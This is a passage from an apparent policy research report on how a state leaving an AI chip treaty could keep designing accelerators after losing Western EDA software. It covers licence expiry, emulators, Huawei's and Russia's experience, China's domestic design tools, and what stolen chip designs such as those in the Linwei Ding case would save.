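The timing of the cutoff matters more than the length of the contracts. If vendors stopped selling when the state gave notice that it was leaving, half of the two-year licences and a third of the three-year ones would have expired by the time it left.

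The averages also make the state's position look a little better than it is, because a design flow stops when any one tool is missing. Suppose a company has a three-year contract with each of the three main vendors and the renewal dates are unrelated. On a random day, the first contract to expire has 9 months left on average, compared with 18 for each contract taken alone. Companies could partly get round this by sharing licences, and a government could order them to.

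Treaty members could shorten how long software keeps working after a cutoff by asking vendors to issue licence keys that expire sooner. Cadence's customers with time-based licences usually pay in equal quarterly instalments, so a vendor could send a three-month key with each payment, and no customer would have more than three months left. Customers would object, because a chip project lasts about two years and a late key could stop it. Vendors would probably object too, because the 2025 ban damaged their reputation in China.

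The US case against Cadence is the best evidence that license keys matter more than the programs themselves. Between September 2016 and December 2021, Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron downloaded Cadence's software after the United States had put them on the Entity List, but BIS found that they didn't receive keys for most of it.

BIS doesn't explain why companies would download the software if they couldn't run it. Some older keys may still have been valid and worked with the newer versions, or the companies may have expected to get keys some other way. In any case, the files gave them little they could legally use.

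### Fixes, updates and expert help

Bug fixes stop at the cutoff, but engineers notice only when they hit a bug they can't work around. This happens most often when they try something new, such as a larger chip or a different kind of package. A team repeating a familiar kind of design already knows which commands to avoid. Customers have also reported bugs in established tools for decades, so a frozen copy should be far more reliable than a young replacement. The worst case is a bug that goes unnoticed during design, such as a timing tool wrongly passing a slow path. Engineers would discover it in the first silicon, and the respin would typically add five to eight months.

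PDK updates matter less to a process already in production than to a new one. Foundries start developing PDKs with EDA vendors 24 months before production, according to SemiAnalysis' *EDA Market Primer*, and tell customers which tools they must use for tape-out. By the time a fab is making chips, the installed tools should already support its process. A state introducing a new process after the cutoff would not have those two years of joint work with EDA vendors.

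The fab keeps revising its process design kit (PDK) after production starts. Richardson and Aarne estimated that revisions come monthly on average, but some foundries may issue them every few weeks and others only every three months. A new PDK doesn't necessarily need new software. The fab's own engineers write much of the PDK, including rules about the minimum width of a wire or the space between two cells, and they can keep changing those numbers in a format that the old tools can read. They need a new version of the tool only when the process has some effect that the old version can't describe, such as one from a new type of transistor.

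Expert help disappears immediately, and losing it would hurt most in the first months. The BIS case gives a rare view of the support an advanced customer receives. That customer, a Chinese military university buying under another name, designed processors for supercomputers that had ranked among the fastest in the world. In its 2019 plan for the account, Cadence promised "Backend Strong Support on 7nm project", where "backend" means physical design. If that team wanted help at 7 nm, a less experienced one would need more.

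A sales plan doesn't show how much support the engineers needed, since vendors offer support partly to sell more software. Customers also keep the experience they gain, so a team that had finished one chip on a process with the vendor's help could probably do the next one without it.

### Hardware emulators

Some design tools are hardware. An emulator is a cabinet of specialised chips that imitates a new chip before it is made, so engineers can run real software on the design and look for faults. Cadence sells an emulator called Palladium and a second product, Protium, that uses FPGAs. Cadence says large tests could take weeks or months without such machines.

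A 1 GHz chip goes through a billion clock cycles in one second. If a software simulator manages 100 cycles a second for a whole large accelerator, it needs about 116 days to simulate that second, while an emulator running at a million cycles a second needs about 17 minutes. Both speeds are assumptions, and real ones vary widely, but the gap is usually roughly this large. Engineers can spread many short tests across thousands of ordinary servers, but they can't easily split one long run, such as starting up the chip's software and training a small model.

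Emulators also make up a large part of what a serious customer buys. BIS listed $45.3 million in deals with the military university, of which hardware sales and loans account for about 70 percent and software sold separately for 6 percent.

A cutoff affects emulators in several ways:

- Cadence leases some machines and lends others. The vendor would want them back, but a state that had left a treaty could simply keep them. In 2020 the Chinese customer's loaned machines were all in use, and it told Cadence that its projects couldn't be delayed any further.
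- Customers can also use emulators remotely in a Cadence-managed cloud. They would lose that access at once.
- The machines need specialists. Cadence sent engineers to supervise installation and repair faults at the university's site, which had neither email nor internet access. When the company planned to move nine pieces of hardware to a new laboratory, an employee warned that the work could affect installations and servicing for other customers.
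- The warranty on Cadence's hardware is generally 90 days, according to Cadence's *Commitments and Contingencies*, so customers depend on service contracts and spare parts after that.

Nobody seems to have published how often emulators fail. A state with a dozen could keep some running for years with parts from the broken ones, but a state with only one might lose it in the first month. Building a replacement is hard. Gorbunov and Danilov (2022) say that Russia lacks the components to build anything like the Palladium emulator. Their article, *Какой могла бы быть программа создания отечественных САПР?*, is an opinion piece on how Russia might develop its own design tools.

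Losing emulators wouldn't prevent a tape-out, because engineers could still simulate the blocks separately and prototype parts of the chip on ordinary FPGAs. But they would find fewer of the faults that appear only when the whole chip runs real software. Taping out without finding those faults would save the state time beforehand but make a respin more likely.

### Whether a foundry would notice unlicensed tools

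If the licence keys expired, the state could keep the tools running only without a licence. The Chinese writers Richardson and Aarne draw on think this would be pointless for advanced chips, because an unlicensed copy falls behind the foundry's current process design kit (PDK). Richardson and Aarne limit that argument to foundries that care about piracy, such as TSMC.

Even for TSMC, the argument is only partly convincing. The finished layout is a file of shapes, which does not show whether the designer paid for the software. The suggestion that a PDK could check the licence of the tool that reads it is also doubtful, since the vendor's own keys already do that. The mismatch of versions is a stronger point, because a foundry that supports only its latest PDK and specifies which tools customers must use for sign-off can refuse a design checked with an old copy.

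None of this would stop a state with its own fab if three conditions held. The government would have to control the fab, so that nobody there rejected a layout because of the software used to make it. The fab would have to keep its process and PDK stable enough for the old tools to work with them. And the state would need engineers who could convert files between formats, write small missing programs and work around bugs without the vendor.

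The requirement to keep the process steady is the most burdensome condition. SMIC and other foundries revise their rules partly to increase the share of dies that work. Freezing the rules does little harm on a mature process, but on a young one it could keep yields low or leave errors in the models that the tools use to predict a chip's speed. A fab could avoid much of this by changing the rules but keeping the file formats, as described above, though it would still miss improvements that needed newer software.

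Engineers' skills also matter, and they vary a lot between countries. Gorbunov and Danilov consider physical synthesis and verification the most laborious steps, and wrote that Russian developers had no significant skills in them. A country in that position could use the imported tools but would struggle to repair or extend them.

It is less certain whether a state could make advanced tools run without license keys. Richardson and Aarne left open whether a company like Huawei could, and a government would have at least as many resources. They doubted that Huawei had done so mainly because of the risk of foreign lawsuits. That reason wouldn't apply to a state that had already accepted sanctions and the risk of military strikes.

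### Huawei's tools after 2019

Huawei is the most useful case because it kept designing advanced chips for years after US vendors had to stop supplying it. Richardson and Aarne heard that Huawei's design software licences ran for either one year or three, and three is more believable because Cadence's licences run for two to three years. If Huawei signed a three-year licence just before the Entity List decision of May 2019, that licence would have expired in May 2022.

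A licence like that would have covered a good part of the work on the Ascend 910B, which appeared in Huawei's documents in October 2022, but it could not have covered the Ascend 950PR. Huawei sent customers samples of the 950PR in January 2026, so the chip must have taped out in 2025, three years after the last such licence would have expired.

Huawei is rumoured to have signed a multi-year deal shortly before the October 2022 controls. It had been on the Entity List for more than three years by then, so an American vendor would have needed BIS's permission to sign, a problem Richardson and Aarne don't discuss. The deal makes more sense if another company signed it, or if the rumour was really about 2019.

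So Huawei must have used something other than ordinary licences for its recent chips. It could have used perpetual licences, unlicensed copies, software bought through intermediaries, Chinese tools or a mixture. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that Huawei had working Chinese tools before the Kirin 9030. If so, frozen American tools had to last only until the replacements were ready, perhaps three to five years.

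Huawei's installed software was capable enough to design chips for SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes. HiSilicon had used it to finish the Kirin 9000 on TSMC's 5 nm process, which is denser than either. SMIC was also a customer of the American vendors until the US added it to the Entity List in December 2020, so it could have written its process design kit for the same tools HiSilicon had.

These dates show that an experienced company could still tape out a new accelerator for a domestic fab about six years after its cutoff began, but not how it kept the work going. If Huawei relied on intermediaries for design software, its tools were never really frozen, and a state facing better enforcement might do worse than Huawei did.

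### Russian designers after 2022

Russia is the only country whose whole chip-design industry lost its Western vendors and didn't get them back. Cadence announced in September 2022 that it was ending its operations there. It had employed 65 people there in 2021, according to *Clean Break* on Leave Russia, a site that tracks companies' withdrawals.

The fullest account of what followed is *Формирование подходов к разработке отечественных САПР СБИС* (Dozhdev, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2025). Its authors include two officials at Russia's industry ministry and two academics at MIET, a Moscow engineering university. They report that foreign vendors stopped technical support, including updates, in 2022, and that official access to the tools has become limited. They also say that the vendors do not support the manufacturing processes now being set up in Russia.

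The article does not report that the installed tools stopped working, although most licences from before the invasion would have expired by the time it appeared. It was written to argue for state spending on Russian replacements, so it would have been the natural place to mention any idle design centres.

Other Russian engineers wrote as if the tools were still available. Gorbunov and Danilov, a few months into the cutoff, worried that designers would keep using the familiar software from the three big vendors and give inspectors reports prepared to hide this. They wanted the first reference designs for the new Russian tools to come from foreign software. Bobkov and Evlampiev (2023), in *Trusted and controlled design route complex-functional VLSI*, described a design flow for 28 to 65 nm chips that still used Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens products alongside Russian ones. All this suggests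 that Russian designers kept working with Western tools for at least a year and probably longer, but the evidence is indirect, since none of these engineers surveyed design centres or listed new tape-outs.

Russia's replacements are much further away. The ministry plans to have domestic digital design tools that support processes down to 90 nm by 2026 and 28 nm by 2029. Contracts for some of the sign-off tools, such as design-rule checking, were due only in 2026. Before the cutoff, two programmes to develop Russian tools had failed to start within five years. If the installed Western software had become useless in 2022, Russia would have lacked the tools to design a modern processor for most of the decade.

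Russia's chip output can't show whether its installed design software kept working, because its best chips depended on foreign fabs. Exovera's *Sanctioned Russian Chipmaker Baikal Electronics May be Resurrecting with Chinese Help* (2025) describes TSMC's withdrawal as crippling for Baikal, since TSMC had made all its chips. Taiwan then restricted exports to Russia of chips that run faster than 25 MHz, have more than 144 pins or handle 32 bits at once, limits that Carnegie Endowment (2023) says cover almost all modern processors. According to Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering Russian Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* (2022), Russia's digital development minister complained that foreign factories had made processors Russia ordered but hadn't delivered them, and he hoped Russia could make its own by 2028.

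Licences for processor IP followed a similar pattern to software licences. A British ban in 2022 stopped Arm, whose processor designs Baikal used, from selling new licences to Russian companies. The ban did not affect IP they had already licensed, according to Computing's *UK bans Russian chip makers from licensing Arm architecture*. But DFNC's *New Challenges for Russian CPUs* reports that Baikal held production licences only for its finished processors, and that redesigning the unfinished ones around an open architecture would take one to two years. That estimate makes sense only if the engineers still had design tools.

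Baikal may yet provide better evidence. Exovera saw signs in 2025 that Baikal was reviving with Chinese help. If it releases a processor it designed after 2022, the chip would show that a Russian team could still finish a modern design. Investigators would still have to find out whether the team used old Western software or new Chinese tools.

### How long frozen tools could last

With valid keys, or a way to work without them, an experienced team could probably keep designing for one unchanged process for three to five years, because the tools already support the process and the fab can keep its files compatible. This estimate is a judgement based on the Huawei and Russian cases. Over time the state would run short of working emulators, lose engineers who knew the software's faults, and want features that the old versions lacked, such as support for new kinds of packaging, but none of these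 problems sets a firm date by which design would have to stop.

If the state couldn't use the software without valid keys, it would have 3 to 36 months before they expired, based on the averages above. Even 3 months might be enough to rerun sign-off on an old layout or finish a chip that was close to tape-out. Porting a modest chip takes well under a year, so the state could finish in time if it had renewed its licences late in the notice period. A new accelerator needs 12 to 24 months before tape-out, so the state could finish one only if vendors had kept selling licences until the end of that period.

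The EDA vendors could narrow these estimates more easily than anyone else. They know when each customer's keys expire, and they could summarize the expiry dates for one country without naming companies. They could also estimate how often a team without support would get stuck by counting the support requests during a typical tape-out reporting faults that stopped work and had no workaround.

A direct test would cost more but be harder to dispute. Two similar teams could take the same accelerator RTL to sign-off on a process already in production, one with current tools and the vendor's help, the other with three-year-old versions, no contact with the vendor and no emulator. If the second team finished only a month or two later, a software cutoff would do little to hinder a state that already had a mature process. The test should include a block that neither team had built before, because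 people who already know the design would hardly miss the vendor's help.

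## China's domestic design software

An experienced team might manage for three to five years with American design tools that no longer receive updates. After that, a state cut off from foreign vendors would need replacements, and it would want some sooner for work the old versions can't handle. Of the likely targets of a cutoff, only China has a sizeable design-software industry.

China's design software industry is still small beside its American rivals. The largest vendor, Empyrean, had revenue of CNY 1.325 billion in 2025 and spent CNY 859 million, or about $120 million, on research, according to its annual report summary (华大九天 2026). Synopsys spends more than $2 billion a year on research. In *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*, a report for the broker China Galaxy Securities, 吴 and 胡 (2025) expected China's market for electronic design automation (EDA) software to grow 20 percent to CNY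 22.2 billion in 2026. That implies about CNY 18.5 billion for 2025, of which Empyrean had roughly 7 percent. A private owner would worry about Empyrean's finances, but a state-owned electronics group holds about a third of its shares and a national chip fund holds another 8 percent.

### Tools for each step

The table follows the design flow. Most of the entries rest on vendors' own statements.

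| Step | Chinese products | Evidence by node |
|---|---|---|
| RTL simulation | Empyrean's Hima Sim; X-Epic; UniVista | RTL has no node |
| Emulation | X-Epic; UniVista; S2C | RTL has no node |
| Synthesis and late logic changes | Empyrean; Easy-Logic | Easy-Logic's tool said to support 5 nm |
| Place and route | X-Times's AmazeSys | Customers' approval claimed, no node given |
| Wire resistance and capacitance | Phlexing's GloryEX; Empyrean's RCExplorer | GloryEX used on a Huawei project, node not given |
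| Timing sign-off | Empyrean's Hima Time | Launched in 2025, no foundry certificate listed |
| Power sign-off | Phlexing's GloryBolt; Empyrean's Hima EMIR | GloryBolt used on the same Huawei project |
| Design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks | Empyrean's Argus | Foundry certificate for 28 nm |
| Analogue circuit simulation | Empyrean's ALPS; Primarius | Foundry certificates for ALPS at 8, 5 and 4 nm |
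| Packages and stacked dies | Xpeedic; Empyrean's Argus 3DIC | No node given |

China is in fairly good shape at the start of the design flow. RTL doesn't contain transistors, so a simulator that works for a 28 nm chip also works for a 7 nm one, and open-source simulators are a fallback. X-Epic and UniVista specialise in verification, while Xpeedic simulates how signals, power and heat behave in a chip's package. All three have released AI agents for their tools, according to udn. Speed and capacity matter more at this stage than the manufacturing process, but there seem to be no independent benchmarks of either.

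Analogue design is the other strong area. Primarius makes a circuit simulator and software that foundries use to fit transistor models to their measurements. Foundries have certified Empyrean's simulator for three advanced nodes, but Empyrean doesn't name the foundries. Samsung sells processes with all three node labels and SMIC doesn't, so the certificates probably don't cover SMIC's N+2 or N+3. SMIC is on the Entity List and has good reason not to advertise which tools it uses, so the lack of public certificates for its 7 nm-class processes is only weak evidence that it doesn't use Empyrean's simulator for them.

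Empyrean says its products cover 80 percent of the main types of digital design tool, but this figure doesn't measure how well each tool works. The most important certificate for an accelerator layout is for Argus, Empyrean's design-rule checker, and it covers processes only down to 28 nm. Empyrean launched a version of Argus for large digital chips in 2025 but lists no certificate for it.

Qiyunfang, a subsidiary of Huawei and the equipment maker SiCarrier, has launched tools for drawing schematics and laying out circuit boards, but a state could not design an accelerator die with them. Xataka reports that Qiyunfang claimed in October 2025 that more than 20,000 engineers were using its software. Nobody has independently verified the number, but it is plausible, since Huawei alone employs about 114,000 people in research and development.

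SEIDA, led by a former Siemens EDA employee, was developing software to fill a gap in China's domestic tools by correcting mask shapes for the blurring of light. It promised the software for early 2024, and Xataka says little has emerged about the company since. But SMIC must already have some way of making this correction, because it is producing 7 nm-class chips.

### Why the missing tools are hard

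Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* (2026) concludes that no Chinese vendor has a full digital flow that competes with Western tools at advanced nodes. The weak steps are synthesis, place and route, and digital sign-off.

Part of the difficulty is algorithmic. There are about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways to put 1,000 cells into 1,000 slots, and one block of an accelerator may have millions of cells. Placement tools therefore minimise an estimate of the total wire length. A common estimate takes the smallest box around the pins that each wire connects, and adds up the widths and heights of the boxes:

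estimated length = Σ over wires [(x_max − x_min) + (y_max − y_min)]

On its own, this formula would pile all the cells in one spot. The tool adds a penalty for crowding, raises it gradually until the cells spread out, and then shifts each cell to a legal position. Researchers have published good methods for these steps, and open-source programs use them. Commercial tools are better mainly at handling other problems at the same time, including the clock tree, the power grid, crowded wiring and paths that are still too slow.

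Synthesis has a similar problem. Many different netlists perform the same function, and the best one depends on wire lengths that aren't known until placement. A tool that estimates those lengths badly will use large, power-hungry gates where small ones would do.

SMIC's lack of EUV machines makes routing harder because its densest layers need several masks. Shapes that are too close together can't share a mask, so if a layer has two masks and three wires all run too close to one another, the routing software has to move one of them. Chinese routers have to avoid such conflicts across the whole chip. Routers for TSMC's 5 nm process face fewer conflicts because it prints many of those layers in a single EUV exposure.

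The tools also need calibrating to the fab's process. An extraction tool such as GloryEX calculates the resistance and capacitance of every wire from its shape and surroundings, so that engineers can predict how fast signals travel. Engineers tune its models against test structures that the fab has made and measured. If the tools predict a delay of 1,000 picoseconds on a path, half of it from wires, and the real wire delay is 10 percent higher than predicted, the path will take 1,050 picoseconds. A chip designed for 1 GHz will then work only up to about 952 MHz.

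Tools from different vendors can also give different results. Place-and-route software makes its own quick estimates of timing. If those differ from the sign-off tool's results, engineers find new timing failures at the end and go back to routing. Synopsys and Cadence each sell both kinds of tool and have spent years making the two match. A flow assembled from several Chinese companies' products needs the same work.

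Bugs take the longest to remove. If a fault shows up in one design out of 200, it will have appeared about 50 times in a tool used for 10,000 designs, and the vendor will have fixed it. After only 20 designs, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody has seen it. In a new tool with 300 such faults, the average design would run into 1.5 of them. Tom's Hardware says chipmakers trust tools only after thousands of tape-outs, which a government can't order in a year or two. It could, though, give its tools many more users and concentrate them on one process, where the same faults would recur sooner.

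### Empyrean's purchases

Empyrean has been trying to buy what it lacks. In *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*, Li (2026) describes the targets as gaps in verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation. Between 8 October and 1 November 2026 Empyrean announced three deals:

- It agreed to pay about CNY 149 million for 6.90 percent of X-Times, which makes a place-and-route tool called AmazeSys, according to 陈 (2026), in *瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪*.
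- It plans to put CNY 150 million, together with its indirect 7.78 percent stake in S2C, into another verification company, Yake Hongyu. 每日经济新闻's *华大九天：拟以1.5亿元及所持思尔芯7.78%股权增资亚科鸿禹* (2026) says the aim is to merge the two companies and strengthen Empyrean's weak position in hardware emulation.
- It plans to buy 50.38 percent of Easy-Logic for CNY 219 million, which would raise its stake to 73.87 percent. Li (2026), in *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps with US$32.9 million Easy-Logic acquisition*, gives the price in dollars. The parties had not signed the agreement when Empyrean announced the deal.

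Together these come to CNY 518 million, more than the CNY 411 million that Empyrean spent on EDA research in the first half of the year.

In its X-Times announcement, Empyrean called place and route a key core tool and wrote that Chinese vendors now had products where they once had none, but still trailed the international level. Empyrean had little reason to admit this gap while promoting its own purchase unless the gap was widely known. According to the announcement, well-known Chinese chip designers have validated AmazeSys and X-Times works closely with the main domestic foundries, but Empyrean doesn't name a process. Empyrean already owned 7.13 percent of another place-and-route developer. It holds only a small minority stake in each company, so it can't simply combine their code.

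Easy-Logic's main product has a narrower use. When engineers find a logic fault late in a project, it works out how to correct the netlist with few changes, so they don't have to redo the whole layout. That could save weeks on an accelerator. The tool supports 5 nm and has nearly 100 commercial customers, according to 证券时报网's *301269，宣布重要收购！* (2026). But 张's *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天，拟出资不超2.2亿元控股“专精特新中小企业”奇捷科技* (2026) puts Easy-Logic's 2025 revenue at only CNY 32 million, so the average customer can't be paying much for it.

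Mergers have been slow to fill the gaps. DoNews reported that Empyrean halted trading in its shares in March 2025 while it planned to buy Xpeedic, then abandoned the deal that July. A government preparing for a breakout could order companies to share code and engineers without agreeing on a price, but the companies would still have to make their programs work together.

### Huawei's claims in 2023 and 2026

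In March 2023 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that the company and its Chinese partners had largely completed domestic design tools for chips at 14 nm and above, and would finish testing them that year. His claim did not cover the 7 nm-class processes that Huawei's accelerators use.

The claim looks generous even at 14 nm, given what Chinese companies have shown since then. Empyrean launched its timing and power sign-off tools for digital chips only in 2025, and its design-rule checking is still publicly certified only down to 28 nm. Huawei might have better tools of its own that it doesn't sell. Or Xu might have meant that a domestic tool existed for each step, which is a much lower standard than a flow that can take a chip from RTL to masks.

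On 24 November 2026, Phlexing, a Hangzhou company that makes the GloryEX and GloryBolt sign-off tools, gave the most specific account so far of its partner Huawei's work with Chinese design tools. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reports that Huawei linked Phlexing's tools with other Chinese tools and tried the chain on an actual chip project. He Qing, Phlexing's chairman, called it the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain. IT之家's *华为与行芯科技打造“韬 EDA”，实现行业首次国产 EDA 工具串链成功* (2026) adds that a chip designer, several fabs and a packaging company took part.

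In 2024, Phlexing and Huawei began developing a shared PDK to cover several processes and chip structures. According to 凤凰网科技's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026), the partnership added 27 product features in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and plans 30 more for 2027. These counts don't measure the tools' accuracy, but tools are calibrated through work like this, which spans three years and several fabs.

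None of these accounts of He Qing's talk identifies the chip, its node or the tools used for synthesis and place and route, or says whether the chip reached tape-out. The two Phlexing products analyse a layout that other software has already drawn. Xataka mentions a large batch of chips, but the Chinese accounts describe only a real project, so it seems safer to assume one trial.

If He Qing is right that this was the first such chain, Huawei probably designed the Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950PR with a mixture of domestic and foreign tools, because both chips came out before the announcement. Ahmad and Wagner's conclusion that Huawei had working domestic tools before the Kirin 9030 could still be correct for some of the steps. But He Qing has products to sell and may have used "first" loosely, or only about chips with stacked layers.

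Huang Yu, Huawei's chief scientist for semiconductor EDA, has been more cautious. He said in October that design tools were the biggest challenge for the company's new approach to chips, according to 东方财富网's *华为黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具* (2026).

### Tools for folded chips

Huawei calls that approach the Tau Scaling Law. Huawei is trying to shorten the time signals take to cross a chip, since it can't easily shrink the transistors without EUV. The main technique, LogicFolding, splits a block of logic between stacked layers. Huawei's *Invent to Excel, Open to Empower* (2026) describes the connection between them as hybrid bonding, which joins separately made layers through tiny metal contacts. Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

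Existing tools from Synopsys and Cadence arrange whole dies in a package, while LogicFolding needs software that can place neighbouring gates on different layers. Timing is also harder to check, because sign-off tools test a chip under many combinations of transistor speed, voltage and temperature, and the two layers may not vary together. If each layer needed 10 combinations, the pair could need 100. He Qing, quoted in City News Service's *Heavy R&D Investment Fuels Huawei's Global Patent Power and AI Chip Breakthroughs* (2026), said that tools have traditionally dealt with one process at a time, whereas these chips combine several.

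In May 2026, within days of Huawei's first presentation of LogicFolding, researchers at Peking University unveiled prototype software that places the gates of all the layers jointly. On open-source circuits, they reported 30 percent less total wire than with a conventional flow. Folding a square block into two layers shrinks each side by a factor of √2, so folding alone would shorten wires that scale with the side by 29 percent. If the researchers compared their result with a flat layout, the software may therefore add little to the benefit of folding. The gain is more impressive if they compared it with layers designed separately and then stacked. The test circuits don't show how well the software would handle a commercial chip.

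Commercial vendors have followed, including Empyrean, which released a version of Argus that checks stacked chips and presented it as support for Huawei's method. Analysts expected Chinese vendors to benefit but thought they were still far from breaking the American hold on the market (Cao, 2026, *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?*).

A state could break out without any of this. Folding puts more transistors in each square millimetre of a package, but the layers together still use about as much wafer area as a flat chip, so folding would do little to ease a wafer shortage. Bonding the layers also adds a step that can fail. The main benefits are shorter wires and lower power. LogicFolding may matter more as practice for Chinese design software companies, because it gives Huawei a reason to use their software where Western products don't fit.

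### Matching Western tools, or making a chip that works

Reports on the gap between Chinese and foreign design software usually compare Chinese tools with the best commercial ones. A withdrawing state can accept a worse chip, so it needs only a layout that passes the fab's checks and produces working accelerators on one 7 nm-class process.

A rough calculation suggests how much weaker design software would reduce the computing power from each wafer and increase the power each chip uses. If a Chinese placement tool can fill only 65 percent of the logic area with cells, where a Western tool manages 75 percent, the logic takes up 15 percent more space. If logic covers half of a 400 mm² die, about the size of the dies in Huawei's Ascend 950, the die grows to 431 mm². With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the share of good dies falls from 45 to 42 percent, and each wafer yields about 13 percent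 fewer good chips. With the 5 percent loss of clock speed from the extraction example as well, the same wafers provide about 17 percent less computing power. If wires account for 40 percent of the chip's power and are 10 percent longer, the chip also draws about 4 percent more power.

These losses are modest. Judging by how far the Ascend 910C trails the H100, Huawei's process and architecture have probably hurt its chips more than weaker design software would.

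The schedule would also slip. If the design needed eight more rounds of placement and routing, at a week each, that would add about two months. If less trustworthy sign-off also raised the chance of a respin by 20 percentage points, and each respin took five to eight months, the expected delay would grow by a little over a month. The total of about three months is a guess for a team that already knows the tools. Engineers who had to learn them mid-project would take longer.

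All of this assumes that the tools work. Worse, the design flow might be unable to finish a large chip, or the rule checker might pass a layout the fab can't make. The November trial makes the first failure less likely but doesn't rule it out, because its node and die size aren't given.

A state would rarely have to rely on domestic tools alone, though. Its engineers could keep an old copy of a Western place-and-route program and use Chinese software for the steps that depend most on the fab's latest measurements, such as extraction and power analysis, where Phlexing has done most of its work. They could also check a Chinese tool's results against those of an old Western one, as long as the process hadn't changed too much from the version the old tool supports. This makes it less urgent for China to close the gap in place and route, which becomes serious only if the state can't run its installed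 copies or wants to design for a new process.

China's tools could also help other states. If a cutoff covered only American and European software, a withdrawing state with its own fab could turn to Empyrean or X-Times, which would have to adapt their tools to the fab's process. To prevent this, a coalition would also need China's cooperation.

### Evidence that would settle it

The clearest sign that China's design tools are good enough for AI chips would be an accelerator of several hundred square millimetres that a Chinese company had taped out on SMIC's N+2 or N+3 process using only domestic tools. A small chip would not test how well the tools handle place and route at scale. The accelerator would also have to be in customers' hands and run close to its planned clock speed.

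A teardown can't show which programs were used to lay out a chip, so the company would have to name the tool it used at each step, ideally in a technical paper that also gives the area, clock speed and number of design rounds. A document in which a foundry accepted Chinese tools for sign-off at a 7 nm-class node would be nearly as good evidence, since the foundry would bear some of the blame for chips that failed.

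If Huawei still has working Western tools, it could compare them more precisely with Chinese ones, without waiting for a new chip, by running the same accelerator RTL through both flows and publishing the differences. It has little reason to do so while export controls remain in force. The choices of companies that can still buy American software may be easier to observe. If Alibaba, for example, switched to a Chinese place-and-route tool without being forced to, that would suggest the tool was already better than "good enough".

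## Theft and covert acquisition of chip designs and tools

A state without an accelerator design, or without good enough tools to make one, could try to steal what it lacked or buy it under another name. Doing this before leaving the agreement would add nothing to its breakout time. The benefit would depend on what it got, because a chip design passes through several forms between the first plans and the masks.

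### What each kind of file would save

| Stolen material | Work it would save | Work left over |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture documents | Part of the first 3–6 months | RTL, verification, layout |
| RTL with its testbenches | Architecture, RTL and much of verification | Learning the code, layout, interface blocks |
| Finished layout | Everything before masks, on the same process | Most of a port, on any other process |
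| Another foundry's PDK | Almost none at the state's own fab | The whole design |
| Process recipes | None, though more chips per wafer may work | The whole design |

Architecture documents record design choices, such as how much memory to put beside each multiply-add array. Architects model many alternatives to make these choices, so stealing the documents would let a thief skip the failed ones. But about 20 engineers can do this design work in a few months, and companies publish much of it. Google's papers describe the general layout of several TPUs, including the size of the arrays.

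RTL is worth more, especially with its testbenches, since verification costs more than any other stage. A copy taken halfway through a project would contain faults the owner hadn't found. The thieves also couldn't ask the original engineers why a block behaves oddly, and the code might have gaps where the owner had used licensed IP. If a team needs two to four months to understand the code, which language models might shorten, and then 6 to 12 months for physical design and sign-off, it would tape out in 8 to 16 months. A new accelerator takes 12 to 24 months, so the theft would save roughly four to eight. This is a guess, and it assumes the state already has interface blocks for its process.

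Stealing a chip's finished layout would save nearly all the design work if the thief had a fab running the same process. It would save little at any other fab, because engineers would have to adapt the design to a different process without the RTL, the code that describes the chip's logic. Few fabs outside TSMC could make chips from a TSMC layout, and a government that controlled a TSMC fab could probably find the file there.

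Stolen manufacturing secrets mainly help the fab. Another foundry's process design kit (PDK) is nearly useless to the state's designers, but its recipes for making chips are more valuable. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 45 percent of 400 mm² dies work. If stolen recipes halved the number of defects, about 67 percent would work, and each wafer would yield about 50 percent more good chips. This would greatly increase output, but it wouldn't make the first production wafer arrive any sooner.

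Stolen RTL would save the most time for states that have advanced fabs but no accelerator companies. These states would also have the fewest engineers able to turn it into a layout. China could use stolen RTL faster but needs it less, because Huawei already has designs in production.

### The files Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-known theft of AI chip secrets involved documents about Google's TPUs. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He copied the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

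Counts of what Linwei Ding took from Google vary. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 files at trial. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* says the expanded indictment of 2025 alleged more than 1,000, and Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) mentions about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. The amount taken is therefore a poor guide to its value.

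The documents in the Google case covered the architecture and functions of Google's TPU chips and GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* lists the main parts of a TPU, including its access to HBM and the links between chips, which a withdrawing state would find hardest to make for itself. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) refers to chip blueprints, but the department's summary of the verdict describes something closer to architecture documents than to RTL or a layout. Documents like these would spare a design team some early decisions. The software might save more time, but only once the state had chips to run it on.

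In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

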